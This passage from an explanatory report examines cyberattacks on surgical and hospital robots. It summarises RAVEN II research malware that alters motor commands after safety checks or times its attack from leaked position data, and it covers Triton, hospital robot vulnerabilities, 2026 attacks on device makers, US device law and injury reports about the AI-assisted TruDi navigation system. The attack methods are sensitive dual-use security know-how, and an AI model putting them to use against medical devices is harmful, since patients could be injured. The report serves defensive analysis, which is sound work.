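Encryption and authentication don't protect against an attacker who drops or delays packets or floods the link. A robot can reject a false packet only after receiving it, and by then the packet has used up capacity on the link. Bonaci and colleagues found the usual network defences poorly suited to surgery, because redirecting all traffic away from the robot also cuts off the surgeon, and sending it through a filtering centre adds delay. They suggest a monitor that detects and blocks suspicious data streams on the link, but they had not tested one. *To Make a Robot Secure* also proposes limiting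 how many commands the robot carries out in a given time, because a sudden burst of packets makes the arms move fast and jerkily.

The team expected that encrypting and authenticating the video would slow it unacceptably, but did not measure this. In the same paper, they recommend authenticating every packet as a minimum, which is hard to reconcile with that expectation. If designers leave the video unprotected to keep it fast, an attacker can still falsify what the surgeon sees.

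The Washington group was also working on what it called operator signatures. Surgeons differ in the forces they apply to the console and how they move the instruments, much as people differ in their handwriting. Software with a record of a surgeon's habits could raise an alarm if somebody else appears to be in control. This might catch a hijacker who has stolen the key, but it would probably not help much against a single false packet, which contains too little movement to compare.

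### Malware inside the controller (2016)

Encryption protects the surgeon's commands only until the control PC decrypts them. Alemzadeh and colleagues, at the University of Illinois, therefore studied a case that the Washington team had set aside, in which an attacker has already installed malware on the control PC. They examined malware that changed the surgeon's input after the control software had received it, and malware that changed the motor commands after the software had checked them. They demonstrated the second attack in detail on a real RAVEN II.

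The malware exploited the check-to-use gap by altering commands while the software was passing them to the interface boards. The boards did not check whether these were still the commands the software had approved. The edited prescription at Tyler had passed through a similar gap, but that depended on the operator's typing speed, whereas the malware always made its change after the check.

At first the malware only recorded the data the PC sent to the boards. This data included the robot's state and was unencrypted, so the researchers could use recordings of several sessions to work out how to recognise each of the robot's four states. They then made the malware wait for the pedal-down state, because a false motor command does nothing while the brakes are on.

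The researchers tried the attack in a simulator before risking the robot. On the real machine, the arms jumped a few millimetres within a few milliseconds, and then both the software and the safety hardware went into emergency stop. In a few cases the jump broke some of the robot's cables. The stop came too late to prevent the jump, which could have torn or perforated a patient's tissue. The malware could also survive a restart, in which case the robot would have stopped again in every session and the surgical team could not have used it.

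The attack was fast enough to go unnoticed. Handing over a command normally took an average of 1.3 microseconds. When the malware altered commands, this rose to 3.6 microseconds, an added delay of about 0.23% of the one-millisecond cycle. The earlier listening stage added more delay, 18.7 microseconds, because the malware also had to send the recordings to the attacker, but this was still less than 2% of the cycle.

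How abruptly an arm can jump depends on where the false value enters the control chain. In *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026) used recordings from the robot to fit a model of the arm's response. In their model, a joint took 9 to 26 ms to complete 90% of its movement after a sudden change in the desired position. A false desired position therefore moves the arm quickly but not instantly, whereas a false motor command acts on the motor directly.

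### Why some false commands had no effect

The Illinois group also simulated thousands of attacks and repeated a representative selection on the robot. Many of the attacks failed even though no safety check stopped them. Small errors in the motor commands did not affect the arm's position unless they lasted more than 64 ms, or about 64 control cycles.

The PID controller corrects the motors in every cycle, so a small error must persist before it can push the arm off course. Even so, 64 ms is only about a third of the time a person needs to react to something they see.

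Larger errors needed less time to move the tip abruptly, and some that lasted only 2 to 16 ms did so without triggering the robot's checks. The checks were more likely to respond to errors that were both large and long. The most dangerous errors were therefore those too strong for the controller to correct but not strong enough to exceed the limits reliably.

The group measured how often the robot's own checks detected the harmful attacks. In 1,925 simulations with altered surgeon's input, they detected 53%. In 1,361 simulations with altered motor commands, they detected 81%, but often only after the arm had moved. The higher rate for motor commands is surprising at first, because these commands had already passed the software's checks, while the altered input still had to pass them.

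A likely explanation is that a false motor command throws the arm off course, and the controller then corrects so strongly that it exceeds the limit on motor current. False input from the console can produce commands that look normal throughout. The two sets of simulations used different kinds of error, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that closing the check-to-use gap would not be enough if the check still measured only current.

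### Why antivirus software would probably have missed the malware

Antivirus software searches for known malicious code or for suspicious activity, such as an unfamiliar program starting up. Alemzadeh and colleagues argue that their malware gave such software little to detect. It ran inside the robot's own control program instead of starting a separate one. The control program still went through its usual steps in the usual order and finished on time, and the altered commands had a valid format. A more thorough search during surgery would have to share each millisecond of processing time with the control loop, and could disturb the robot's movements if it took too long.

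The researchers did not test any antivirus product, so this is only a plausible argument. It is strongest for checks made while the robot is operating. The malware had to add something to the software on the PC, and comparing that software with a trusted copy before surgery, when there is no time pressure, might reveal the addition. Alemzadeh and colleagues mention such comparisons, known as software attestation, but object that they may slow the system down and would still not eliminate the check-to-use gap. The second objection is correct, but the comparison could still help against malware that is already installed.

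*Safety-critical Cyber-physical Attacks* (Lin, Alemzadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes a problem that surgical robots share with power grids. An attacker can replace one valid command with another, and software that monitors only the computer finds nothing unusual. The Illinois group therefore proposed a runtime monitor that predicts the robot arm's movement.

Lin and colleagues also point out that an arm's sudden jump does not show what caused it or how an attacker got in. A technician who responds by replacing a motor or a cable would leave the malware in place.

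### Malware that chooses its moment (2019)

The pedal only roughly indicates when a patient is in danger, because surgeons also press it while moving an instrument through open space. A sudden jolt then would do little harm and might expose the attack. *Smart Malware that Uses Leaked Control Data of Robotic Applications* (Chung, Li and colleagues, 2019) investigated whether malware could detect on its own when the robot was doing delicate work. Several of the researchers had taken part in the 2016 study.

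The team targeted a RAVEN II with an experimental feature that lets the surgeon feel resistance when an instrument touches something. The software calculated this resistance from the images of a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point on a surface. The team ran the whole experiment in simulation to avoid damaging the robot, but the camera recorded real objects on a table.

The parts of the robot's software exchanged data through the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework that more than 125 kinds of robot used at the time. The most common version of ROS did not verify which programs joined the exchange. The malware could therefore run on an outside computer with access to the robot's network, read the position of the instrument's tip and later take the place of a genuine program. Because the malware did its calculations on the outside computer, security software on the robot's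 own computers had little to detect. The malware added about 0.24% to the normal network traffic.

The malware used clustering, a form of machine learning that groups nearby points, to search for places where the tip lingered. A dense group of positions probably meant that the surgeon was working there, while scattered positions probably meant that the instrument was moving elsewhere. The team tried this in three mock procedures, with the operator working on one, two or three regions of an object. They counted a trigger as successful if the tip was within 10 mm of the object at that moment.

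With one region, 99.9% of the malware's triggers occurred within 7.1 mm of the object, compared with 80.3% for a trigger based on the pedal. With three regions, 3.2% of the malware's triggers were unsuccessful, compared with 19.2% for the pedal. Machine learning made the trigger more precise, but the simpler pedal-based trigger already worked about four times out of five.

The researchers had no recordings of real operations, so these results depend on movements they invented. They also adjusted the clustering by trial and error, which they admit an attacker with limited information could not do. They chose their settings on the assumption that critical work takes up at least a tenth of an operation. One of the two sources for this assumption is a study of the critical portions of anaesthesia, which may not coincide with those of surgery.

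Once triggered, the malware corrupted the data the software used to calculate resistance. It deleted depth measurements, shifted the depth image sideways or moved the reference point for measuring distances. In the simulator, the instrument then went through the object's surface, where the surgeon should have felt resistance. Because the malware falsified the feedback without altering the surgeon's commands, this was a case of intention manipulation, which the Washington team had described four years earlier but not tested separately.

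In one demonstration the malware deleted 90% of the depth measurements, which Chung and colleagues acknowledge is an unrealistically large share. They did not test whether a surgeon who was also watching the video would have noticed the problem and pulled back. They designed all the corruptions to resemble accidents, such as a faulty sensor or data lost in transmission, so that an administrator would look for a defect rather than an intruder.

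Unlike the 2016 malware, this attack might have been exposed by ordinary checks on the incoming data, because it changed the raw data before any safety check could examine them. Chung and colleagues concede this and recommend verifying which program sent the data, or adding a second sensor for comparison.

### Why dormant malware passes tests

The 2016 and 2019 malware were both dormant, doing no harm until a particular condition, the trigger, occurred. Until then the robot carried out its normal commands and software, and a test of its movements would have given normal results.

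The RAVEN II tests its mechanical and electronic parts each time it starts up. The 2016 malware activated only in the pedal-down state, which comes only after these tests. A tester who then pressed the pedal and moved the arms would have triggered it. The 2019 malware activated only when the instrument returned to a place where it had spent a lot of time, so a tester who only moved the arms briefly would probably have seen nothing.

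A simple calculation shows how much testing can achieve. If each test has a probability *p* of meeting the trigger, the probability that *n* independent tests all miss it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each test has a 1% chance of meeting the trigger condition, a series of 100 tests will miss the trigger about 37% of the time, but a series of 500 will miss it less than 1% of the time. More testing helps against an accidental fault such as the Therac-25's counter, which returned to zero during both testing and treatment. An attacker, however, can choose a condition that occurs during surgery but never during tests, such as an operation that has already lasted two hours. The chance is then zero, and repeating the tests will never reveal the trigger.

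Testers can raise *p* by making their tests resemble real operations in movement and duration. They can also examine the software itself, because dormant code is still present.

Dormant malware can leave other traces. When the 2019 malware took over from a genuine program, ROS shut that program down, which rarely happens in normal use. Chung and colleagues built a safety module that recognises this event, blocks the takeover and can return the robot to a preset position. They would have to reconsider the automatic return for real surgery, because an arm that moves by itself while its instrument is inside a patient is also a hazard. ROS 2, a newer version of the framework, can authenticate programs and encrypt their messages, but developers have to rewrite existing software to use it and must also switch on the protection and configure it correctly.

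### Did the experiments assume too much?

All three experiments skipped gaining access to the system, which may be the hardest part of a real attack. The Washington team connected its computer directly to the network between the console and the robot. The Illinois group assumed in 2016 that its malware was already on the control PC, and in 2019 that the attacker had access to the robot's internal network. It is unsurprising that someone who controls a machine's computer can make it misbehave.

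Alemzadeh and colleagues anticipated this objection and argue that access to a robot's control system is "not only feasible but quite probable". They point to intrusions into hospital networks through other medical devices, stolen passwords and newly discovered flaws in common operating systems. They also cite a report that firewalls protecting surgical robots could crash when someone scanned them for weaknesses. Their malware needed only ordinary user rights on the control PC, not administrator rights. Chung and colleagues add that other researchers scanned the public internet and found more than 100 computers running ROS that anyone could reach.

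This evidence shows that attackers get into hospital networks and that some robots are poorly protected, but not that anyone has reached a surgical robot's controller through a hospital network. None of the three experiments tested this route. "Quite probable" was therefore a stronger claim than the evidence supported.

The 2016 experiment is still informative, because safety checks exist for when something has already gone wrong. The RAVEN II's separate safety processor did not prevent the jump, because the control PC was still sending its alive signal. This result does not depend on how the malware got onto the PC, and an accidental fault that changed the commands at the same point would have escaped the same checks.

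### From a research robot to commercial ones

The 2015 attacks on the link are the least applicable to commercial robots. The University of Washington explained that robots approved for use on patients use a different communication channel and typically do not rely on public networks, which would make the attacks much harder. The da Vinci uses a dedicated private connection between a console and arms in the same operating room. The RAVEN II accepted packets from any source, which was almost certainly an oversight and easy to correct, according to *To Make a Robot Secure*. The results matter more when the surgeon and the patient are far apart, as in 2001, when a surgeon in New York used a robot called Zeus to operate on a patient in Strasbourg.

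The 2016 findings may apply to other robots, because they concern a design in which software checks a command and simpler hardware carries it out. However, Alemzadeh and colleagues did not attack a commercial robot, and the public documents behind their comparison give only the general design. A manufacturer may have added checks closer to the motors. The da Vinci's second set of position sensors would not necessarily help, because a false motor command moves the joint itself, and both sets of sensors might then report the same unintended position.

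The 2019 attack depended on ROS and on an experimental form of force feedback. The da Vinci did not offer its surgeons force feedback at the time, so the attack would have had no feedback to corrupt. The method of choosing when to attack could work on any robot whose position data an attacker can read, but the attacker would have to adapt the harmful change to the particular machine.

A manufacturer could resolve much of this uncertainty in its own laboratory by altering a motor command after the last software check and measuring how far the instrument moves before the brakes lock. None of the three studies includes this measurement for a commercial surgical robot.

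## Malware outside the laboratory: safety controllers, hospital robots and device makers

The RAVEN II experiments began with the attacker already on the network or inside the controller. Outside the laboratory, intruders have reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant and the office networks of companies that make surgical robots. Security researchers have also found serious flaws in robots that hospitals and factories use. Malware did not move a surgical robot against its operator's commands in any of these cases. That doesn't prove it has never happened, since a hospital could mistake an attack for a broken part.

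### Triton: malware in the safety controller

A petrochemical plant has two sets of computers. One runs the process, and the other, called a safety instrumented system, monitors for dangerous conditions and shuts the plant down automatically. The RAVEN II's safety processor has a similar role. In 2017, intruders installed malware, which investigators named Triton, on the safety controllers of a plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers were Triconex models made by the French company Schneider Electric.

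The energy news service E&E News identified the plant as the Petro Rabigh complex on the Red Sea and reconstructed the events from interviews and unpublished documents. The first sign came in June, when a Triconex unit shut down part of the plant although everything seemed to be working normally. Schneider Electric's specialists ran tests on site, took the unit back to their laboratory and found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted.

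On the evening of 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems took part of the complex offline. The engineers in the control room again saw nothing wrong on their screens. This time investigators looked beyond the controller. Engineers noticed unusual traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations, although the two should have been isolated from each other, and investigators then found the Triton files. The malware had compromised at least six controllers, and the plant stayed down for more than a week.

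AECL's engineers had likewise found no fault after the first overdose at Tyler. Schneider Electric's specialists were called to a unit that appeared to be malfunctioning, so they had little reason to suspect that someone had rewritten its program. According to E&E News, analysts consider the June visit a missed chance to catch the intruders.

The intruders probably did not intend either shutdown. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* announced charges in March 2022 against an employee of a Russian military research institute. According to the indictment, Triton was meant to let the refinery run unsafely while appearing to run normally, but it caused a fault that led to two automatic shutdowns. No court has tested these allegations. In an analysis quoted by Security Affairs, the security company FireEye, which investigated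 the attack, similarly judged with "moderate confidence" that the attacker was developing the ability to cause physical damage and shut down the plant by accident.

### What stopped the plant

The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the August shutdown to bugs in the malware, which several controllers detected as an anomaly. CRN's *Safety Concerns Emerge From Triton Malware Targeting Industrial Control Systems* quotes FireEye's more precise explanation. Each safety controller contains redundant processors that should all hold the same program. A routine check found that their programs differed, and the controllers shut the process down.

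The defence therefore worked, but with a good deal of luck. The check compared the processors with one another, so malware that changed them all in the same way might have passed it. The next version of Triton might have contained fewer bugs. The controllers could also respond safely by stopping the refinery, because nobody had to finish an operation first.

A disabled safety controller is hard to notice because a healthy one also does nothing visible on most days. The difference appears only when the plant needs it. Engineers express this with a simple product. If dangerous conditions arise *d* times a year, and the safety system fails to respond with probability *q*, then the expected number of accidents a year is

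*f* = *d* · *q*

Suppose a dangerous condition arises at a plant once in ten years on average, and the safety system misses one in a thousand. An accident then happens on average once in 10,000 years. If malware disables the safety system, *q* becomes 1 and the average time between accidents falls to ten years, although the plant's daily operation has not changed.

Even this is too optimistic, because the calculation treats the dangerous condition and the failed response as independent events. An intruder who controls both the control system and the safety controllers can cause the dangerous condition and block the response at the same time. E&E News reports that investigators concluded the intruders at Petro Rabigh had breached the control system as well.

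The RAVEN II malware did not alter the safety processor, but relied on the control PC to keep signalling to it that operation was normal. Triton reprogrammed the safety computer itself. A physically separate safety computer therefore still needs its own measurements of what the machine is doing and protection against tampering with its program.

Each Triconex controller has a physical key switch. Software cannot turn the key, so the switch is a hardware interlock of the kind that Leveson and Turner recommend. It failed at Petro Rabigh because staff had left controllers in "program" mode, and according to E&E News the intruders could overwrite only those controllers.

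The FBI recommends regular audits of these keys and an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode. It also advises operators to keep safety systems on isolated networks, lock the controllers in cabinets, and use a one-way gateway, which lets data out of the safety system but not in. Most of this would suit a surgical robot too. A manufacturer could, for example, fit a switch that permits changes to the safety processor's program only during maintenance, and prevent the robot from starting an operation while the switch is on.

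Triton is weaker evidence of how likely such an attack is in a hospital. The malware was designed for one controller model and a narrow range of software versions. FireEye believed that the attackers had built and tested it in advance, which would have required access to the equipment. The US government attributes the work to a state research institute. An attacker with those resources could presumably study a surgical robot in the same way, but would need a reason to do so.

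### Hospital delivery robots

Hospitals also use robots that never touch a patient, such as the Aethon TUG, a wheeled robot that carries medication, laboratory samples and meal trays through the corridors. A central computer, the Home Base Server, controls the robots. In April 2022 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory on flaws in this server. The security company Cynerio had named the flaws JekyllBot:5.

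CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server* warns that an intruder could have stopped the service, taken full control of the robots' functions or read sensitive information. The attack was not complex and could be carried out remotely. One flaw was missing authorisation, meaning the server did not properly check whether users were allowed to do what they requested. The RAVEN II had a related weakness, since it accepted valid packets from any source. The consequences could spread further on the TUG because a single server directs the robots.

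The most obvious danger to patients is delay. The Hacker News' *JekyllBot:5 Flaws Let Attackers Take Control of Aethon TUG Hospital Robots* reports that attackers could interfere with the timely delivery of medication and laboratory samples. An intruder could also steer a robot into a person or use it to block a corridor. The flaws made all of this possible, but the advisory does not report an attack.

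The flaws affected every version of the server software before version 24. The US health department's cybersecurity centre, HC3, wrote in its *ICS Advisory* (2022) that Aethon had put a mitigation plan into effect, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2022) urged users to install the updates. Neither notice gives the number of hospitals that installed them.

### A flaw in a common robot controller

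In May 2026 a similar problem came to light in the controllers of Universal Robots, a Danish company whose robot arms work beside people in factories. Vera Mens, a researcher at the security company Claroty, discovered the flaw, which is catalogued as CVE-2026-8153. According to Universal Robots' advisory, someone with access to one of the controller's network services could run commands on the robot's operating system without logging in. SecurityWeek reported that the flaw affected the PolyScope 5 software until the company fixed it in version 5.25.1.

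On the day the flaw was published, CISA assessed its exploitation as "none", according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026). A later entry in another database, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-38911 · Universal Robots · Polyscope* (2026), describes the flaw as exploited in the wild. CISA's record can neither confirm nor rule this out, because it covers only what was known at disclosure.

The main objection to the 2016 RAVEN II experiment was that the researchers assumed an attacker already had a foothold on the control PC. On an unpatched Universal Robots controller, an attacker who had reached the robot's network and could connect to the right service could have gained such a foothold. The attacker's control over the arm would then depend on where its speed and force limits are enforced. If a separate safety computer enforces them, control of the operating system alone may not be enough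 to exceed them.

CVE-2026-8153 and the most serious of the TUG flaws each received a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, and for a flaw whose direct effects stay within one component, version 3.1 calculates it as

score = 6.42 · [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)] + 8.22 · *V* · *L* · *P* · *U*

*C*, *I* and *A* stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0.56 when the loss is high. The other four terms measure how easy the attack is: whether it works over a network (0.85), is simple (0.77), needs no account (0.85) and needs no help from a user (0.85). Universal Robots gave its flaw the worst rating on all seven. The two parts come to 5.87 and 3.89, and their sum, 9.76, rounds up to 9.8.

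The formula has no term for physical injury, so an office mail server with the same kind of flaw would also score 9.8. The score helps a hospital decide how urgently to install an update, but it cannot replace a hazard analysis that traces how a false command would move the instrument.

### The attack on Stryker

Stryker, an American manufacturer, makes the Mako, a robotic arm for hip, knee and shoulder surgery. On 11 March 2026 an intruder wiped much of the company's internal computer infrastructure. Stryker (2026) told customers in a letter of 16 March that the intruder had used Microsoft Intune, a legitimate tool for managing staff devices remotely. The wipe left laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers inoperable. Handala, a hacking group linked to Iran, claimed responsibility, according to the Reuters report in CNA's *Stryker cyberattack delays surgeries for some patients, Bloomberg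 News reports*.

The letter also assured customers that the intruder had deployed no malware. The company corrected this a week later. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) explain that investigators had since found a malicious file, which the intruder had used to run commands and hide his activity. The file could not spread to other systems. The correction is a reason to be cautious about what any company says in the first days after an attack, including which products it says are safe.

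Stryker maintained throughout that the attack had affected none of its products. Its reason for the Mako was that the robot is "not a connected device". Surgical plans reach the robot on flash drives or discs, and staff could also plan knee operations directly on it. This argument is stronger than a general assurance because an intruder in Stryker's office network had no network path to the robot. Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks security team that Stryker had hired, also found no evidence that the intruder had entered customers' systems.

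A robot without a network connection can still receive harmful data. Anything that alters a plan before someone copies it to the flash drive can influence where the robot cuts. Stryker stated that it encrypts the data on the drives and that automated checks display an error if the uploaded plan does not match the expected one. These checks help if somebody swaps or damages a plan on the way, but not if an intruder alters it at its source, because the altered plan would then be the expected one. Stryker reported no sign that this had happened.

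Shipping delays for Stryker's personalised implants forced hospitals to reschedule some of the operations planned for the week of 16 March. The Ukrainian news agency UNN, citing Bloomberg, reported in *Cyberattack on Stryker causes hospital operation delays* that hospitals also had difficulty using Stryker equipment, including surgical robots. Reuters' summary of Bloomberg's reporting mentions only the delayed personalised products. The claim about robots is second-hand and conflicts with Stryker's own account, so it is weak evidence that any robot failed. Missing implants or instruments could also make a working robot unusable for a particular operation.

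The disruption lasted for weeks. Stryker announced in early April that its factories were fully operational again, according to NeuroNews' *Stryker's global manufacturing network now "fully operational" following cyberattack* (2026). Healthcare Dive reported that the company's chief executive later told investors the attack had "meaningfully" affected first-quarter growth.

### Why loss of service is the commoner harm

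Other attacks on device makers in 2026 followed a similar pattern. In March, Intuitive (2026), the maker of the da Vinci, disclosed that an intruder had used a deceptive (phishing) message to access information in some of its internal business applications. The company said that it keeps the networks for its business applications, factories and robots separate, and that the da Vinci remained safe and operational. In late August, a network outage left Boston Scientific, which makes heart implants among other devices, unable to process and ship orders, according to its *Archived update on cybersecurity incident* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Boston Scientific Says Unlikely to Meet 2026 Forecast After Cyberattack Disruption* (2026) reported that by September the company no longer expected to meet its financial forecast for the year.

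The outage also affected the monitoring of patients at home. A later notice, Boston Scientific's *Archived update on cybersecurity incident*, says that some implanted heart devices would send their recorded data only after the company had restored its systems and the devices had paired with the home monitoring equipment. During this delay, a doctor who relies on remote monitoring would not have the data.

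According to MedTech Dive, other device companies, including Medtronic and Abbott, reported attacks in recent months, but most said their operations were not affected. The harm that occurred came from things that stopped working or did not arrive.

A device maker's office network is easier to attack than its robots. Nearly every company uses the same kinds of office computers, so an intruder can use the same methods against a device maker as against a bank. To make a robot move in a chosen way, he has to understand that particular model, as the builders of Triton understood one version of one controller. He must also get from the office network to a machine that may not be connected to it. An attacker who wants money or publicity can get either by halting deliveries.

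Precautions can also interrupt services. Disconnecting a system as a precaution, like an unnecessary emergency stop, protects against one danger but creates another. Stryker's LIFENET system, which transmits patient data from emergency care, kept working during the attack, but the company learned that some hospitals and suppliers of patient-record software might have paused their transmissions.

The comparison is biased because everyone notices when orders stop, whereas a small change in a robot's movement may look like wear or a surgeon's slip. Loss of service is certainly the more common harm among the attacks that companies have disclosed. It is probably more common overall, but it is impossible to tell from the available cases by how much.

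### What US law requires of connected devices

In December 2022 the US Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. A company that has applied to market such a device since 29 March 2023 must do the following:

- submit a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after the device is on sale, including a procedure for outsiders to report them;
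- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and provide updates, on a regular schedule for known unacceptable vulnerabilities and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks;
- supply a software bill of materials, a list of the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components in the device.

The component list is useful when someone finds a flaw in a product that other manufacturers build into their own. If a medical robot contained the PolyScope software, for example, its maker could see at once from the list that CVE-2026-8153 might affect it. Without a list, someone would have to investigate each model.

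The FDA's guidance on cybersecurity in medical devices explains how companies can meet these requirements. It is not binding, but reviewers use it when they assess applications. The FDA recommends a threat model, a systematic account of who might attack the device, by what route and with what effect. It also advises manufacturers to assume that the hospital network is hostile and that an attacker can alter, drop or replay messages. The Washington team altered and dropped messages in its RAVEN II experiments, so a manufacturer who followed this advice would have had to consider both attacks before selling the robot.

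In its June 2025 revision, the FDA also interpreted the ability to connect to the internet broadly. It included unintentional connections and counted hardware connectors, such as USB ports, as features that can provide this ability. A manufacturer therefore cannot assume that a robot falls outside the law just because hospitals normally use it offline.

### Older devices and other gaps

A robot cleared by the FDA before the end of March 2023 does not have to meet section 524B unless its maker changes it in a way that requires a new application. Many of the surgical robots that Lee and colleagues identified probably entered the market under the earlier rules. Their makers still have a general duty to correct dangerous devices, and some may have improved security voluntarily. But hospitals cannot count on getting a component list or regular updates for these robots.

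An update also protects only the machines it is installed on. Schneider Electric released a version of its safety controller that addressed the Triton vulnerability in June 2018, about ten months after the August shutdown. In March 2022, more than four years after the attack became public, the FBI warned that older, vulnerable versions were still in use in critical industry.

Hospitals have understandable reasons to be slow to install updates. Installing one takes a robot out of service, and the manufacturer must first verify that the new software has not introduced a fault. If a device will never receive an update, the hospital can still separate the device's network from other networks in the building, restrict physical access and scan every flash drive before use. The FBI recommends all three measures for industrial safety systems. They make the flaw harder to reach but do not remove it.

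Some other systems fall partly or wholly outside section 524B, regardless of age. A robot that only carries supplies, such as the TUG, is probably not legally a medical device. The law covers a device and its related systems, which would not normally include the manufacturer's ordering and shipping computers. Stryker could therefore have complied fully for every robot it sold and still been unable to deliver the implants.

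## The TruDi navigation system: injury reports after AI was added

A wrong surgical plan can lead a working robot to cut in the wrong place, and a surgeon operating by hand can make the same mistake if the picture guiding her is wrong. The TruDi Navigation System, sold by the American company Acclarent, shows surgeons where their instruments are during operations on the sinuses, the air-filled cavities around the nose. It is not a robot and has no motors, so a wrong picture harms a patient only when a surgeon relies on it and moves her own hand. TruDi therefore lets us examine errors of perception separately from errors of robotic movement.

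Acclarent added AI to the TruDi navigation system in 2021. The FDA then received far more reports of malfunctions and injuries, and two patients who suffered strokes have sued.

### How the system locates an instrument

Sinus surgeons usually work through the nostrils, with thin instruments and a small camera. The eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries, which supply the brain with blood, are close by, in places behind bone less than a millimetre thick. Blood or diseased tissue can hide the usual landmarks from the camera. Image-guided navigation gives the surgeon a second source of information, in four steps:

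1. **Scan.** Before the operation, the hospital takes a CT or MRI scan of the patient's head.
2. **Registration.** In the operating room, staff typically touch or trace points on the patient's face with a tracked probe. The software aligns these points with the face in the scan.
3. **Tracking.** The system follows a magnetic sensor in the instrument.
4. **Display.** The software converts the sensor's position into scan coordinates and marks the instrument's tip on the image.

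The TruDi Curette is a scraping instrument with a sensor in its tip. FDA records republished by the company Innolitics confirm that the surgeon sees the tip's position live, but on a scan taken before the operation (Innolitics). The scan therefore does not show tissue that the surgeon has since removed or displaced.

Registration is a problem in geometry. If *p*ᵢ are the points measured on the patient and *q*ᵢ the matching points in the scan, the software looks for the rotation *R* and the shift *t* that make this sum as small as possible:

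Σ |*R* · *p*ᵢ + *t* − *q*ᵢ|²

A small sum means that the points on the face fit well, but the fit may still be poor deep inside the head, because the shift caused by a slight rotation error grows with distance from the centre of the rotation. At a distance *d* from that centre, an error of *θ* radians moves the displayed position by about *d* · *θ*. An error of 2 degrees, or 0.035 radians, shifts a point 70 mm away by about 2.4 mm. That could show the instrument on the wrong side of a thin wall of bone, even though the face in the scan lines up almost perfectly with the patient's.

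Tracking also adds error. If the registration and tracking errors are independent, the typical total is roughly √(registration error² + tracking error²). With 2 mm from registration and 0.5 mm from tracking, the total is 2.06 mm, so better tracking would barely help.

Surgeons can check the alignment by touching a landmark they recognise through the camera and seeing whether the display shows the instrument's tip there. This check works best close to the landmark and tests only the instrument used, so it will not reveal whether the software misplaces the tip of another.

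### What Acclarent added in 2021

On 30 September 2021, Acclarent (2021) announced TruSeg and TruPath, two features that use machine learning for planning and navigation. In February 2026, Reuters published an investigation into AI in medical devices, which Tuoi Tre News reprinted in full as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). According to the investigation, the software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses.

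As advertised, then, the AI interprets the scan rather than measuring where the instrument is. A labelling error could still be dangerous. In ENTtoday (2022), a surgeon who consults for Acclarent explained that some navigation systems let surgeons mark a structure such as an artery and warn them when an instrument approaches it. If the software drew the artery in the wrong place, the warning could come too late or not at all, even if the system showed the instrument's position on the scan correctly.

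### The reports to the FDA

TruDi had been on sale for about three years when Acclarent added the AI. Until then, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Between late 2021 and November 2025, the agency received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, in which at least 10 people were injured. According to Reuters, in most of the injury reports the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments.

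In one reported case, cerebrospinal fluid, the liquid around the brain, leaked from a patient's nose. In another, a surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients reportedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

All these reports are unconfirmed. Like those on surgical robots, they do not establish the cause, and several may describe the same incident. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent from Johnson & Johnson in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between TruDi or its AI and the alleged injuries.

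### The two lawsuits

Erin Ralph had sinus surgery in Fort Worth, Texas, in June 2022. The surgeon used a small balloon to widen a sinus opening and relied on TruDi to confirm where his instruments were. Ralph's lawsuit alleges that the system "misled and misdirected" him, and that damage to a carotid artery caused a clot and then a stroke. According to a fundraising appeal, surgeons later removed part of her skull to make room for her swelling brain.

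Donna Fernihough had a similar operation in May 2023. Her lawsuit alleges that a carotid artery "blew" during the procedure and that she had a stroke the same day. It also claims that Acclarent wanted AI in TruDi "as a marketing tool" and aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before releasing it. Even if that figure is genuine, it is hard to interpret without knowing what the company measured. Correctly labelling 80% of structures is very different from correctly labelling 80% of the points within each structure, and neither measures how accurately the system locates an instrument.

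The same surgeon performed both operations. Fernihough alleges in the suit that the surgeon warned Acclarent of unresolved problems before it added the AI. Reuters could not confirm this. He consulted for Acclarent from 2014 and received more than $550,000 in fees through 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. He presumably knew the system well, so inexperience is a less likely explanation. But two injuries in one surgeon's patients are not enough to separate the effect of the device from that of his technique or his choice of patients. His lawyer said he could not comment because of patient privacy and the continuing litigation.

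Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says that it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Acclarent had earlier described a larger role in its publicity. A Hearing Review article on the launch says that Acclarent developed the system with Biosense Webster, which makes technology for treating heart rhythm disorders.

Before she sued Acclarent, Ralph tried to get evidence from the company. A Texas trial court ordered it to hand over documents and answer questions under oath, but an appeals court overturned the order in June 2024. Walker (2024) wrote in the court's opinion, *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, that Ralph had not shown why she needed this evidence before suing. The decision concerned procedure and did not settle whether TruDi was defective.

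The opinion shows how uncertain the cause was. Ralph wanted to find out whether the surgeon had been negligent, the doctor monitoring her nervous system had misread or failed to pass on information, or TruDi itself was defective. Her lawyer said that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery", and that, according to the monitoring company, everything had seemed to work properly. These are the lawyer's descriptions of evidence, not findings by the court. He was imprecise on at least one point, as he said AI had been added "a couple of years" before Ralph's operation, when it had been added about nine months before.

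Both suits were still under way in February 2026, and no ruling on the cause of the strokes appears to have followed.

### Did the AI cause the errors?

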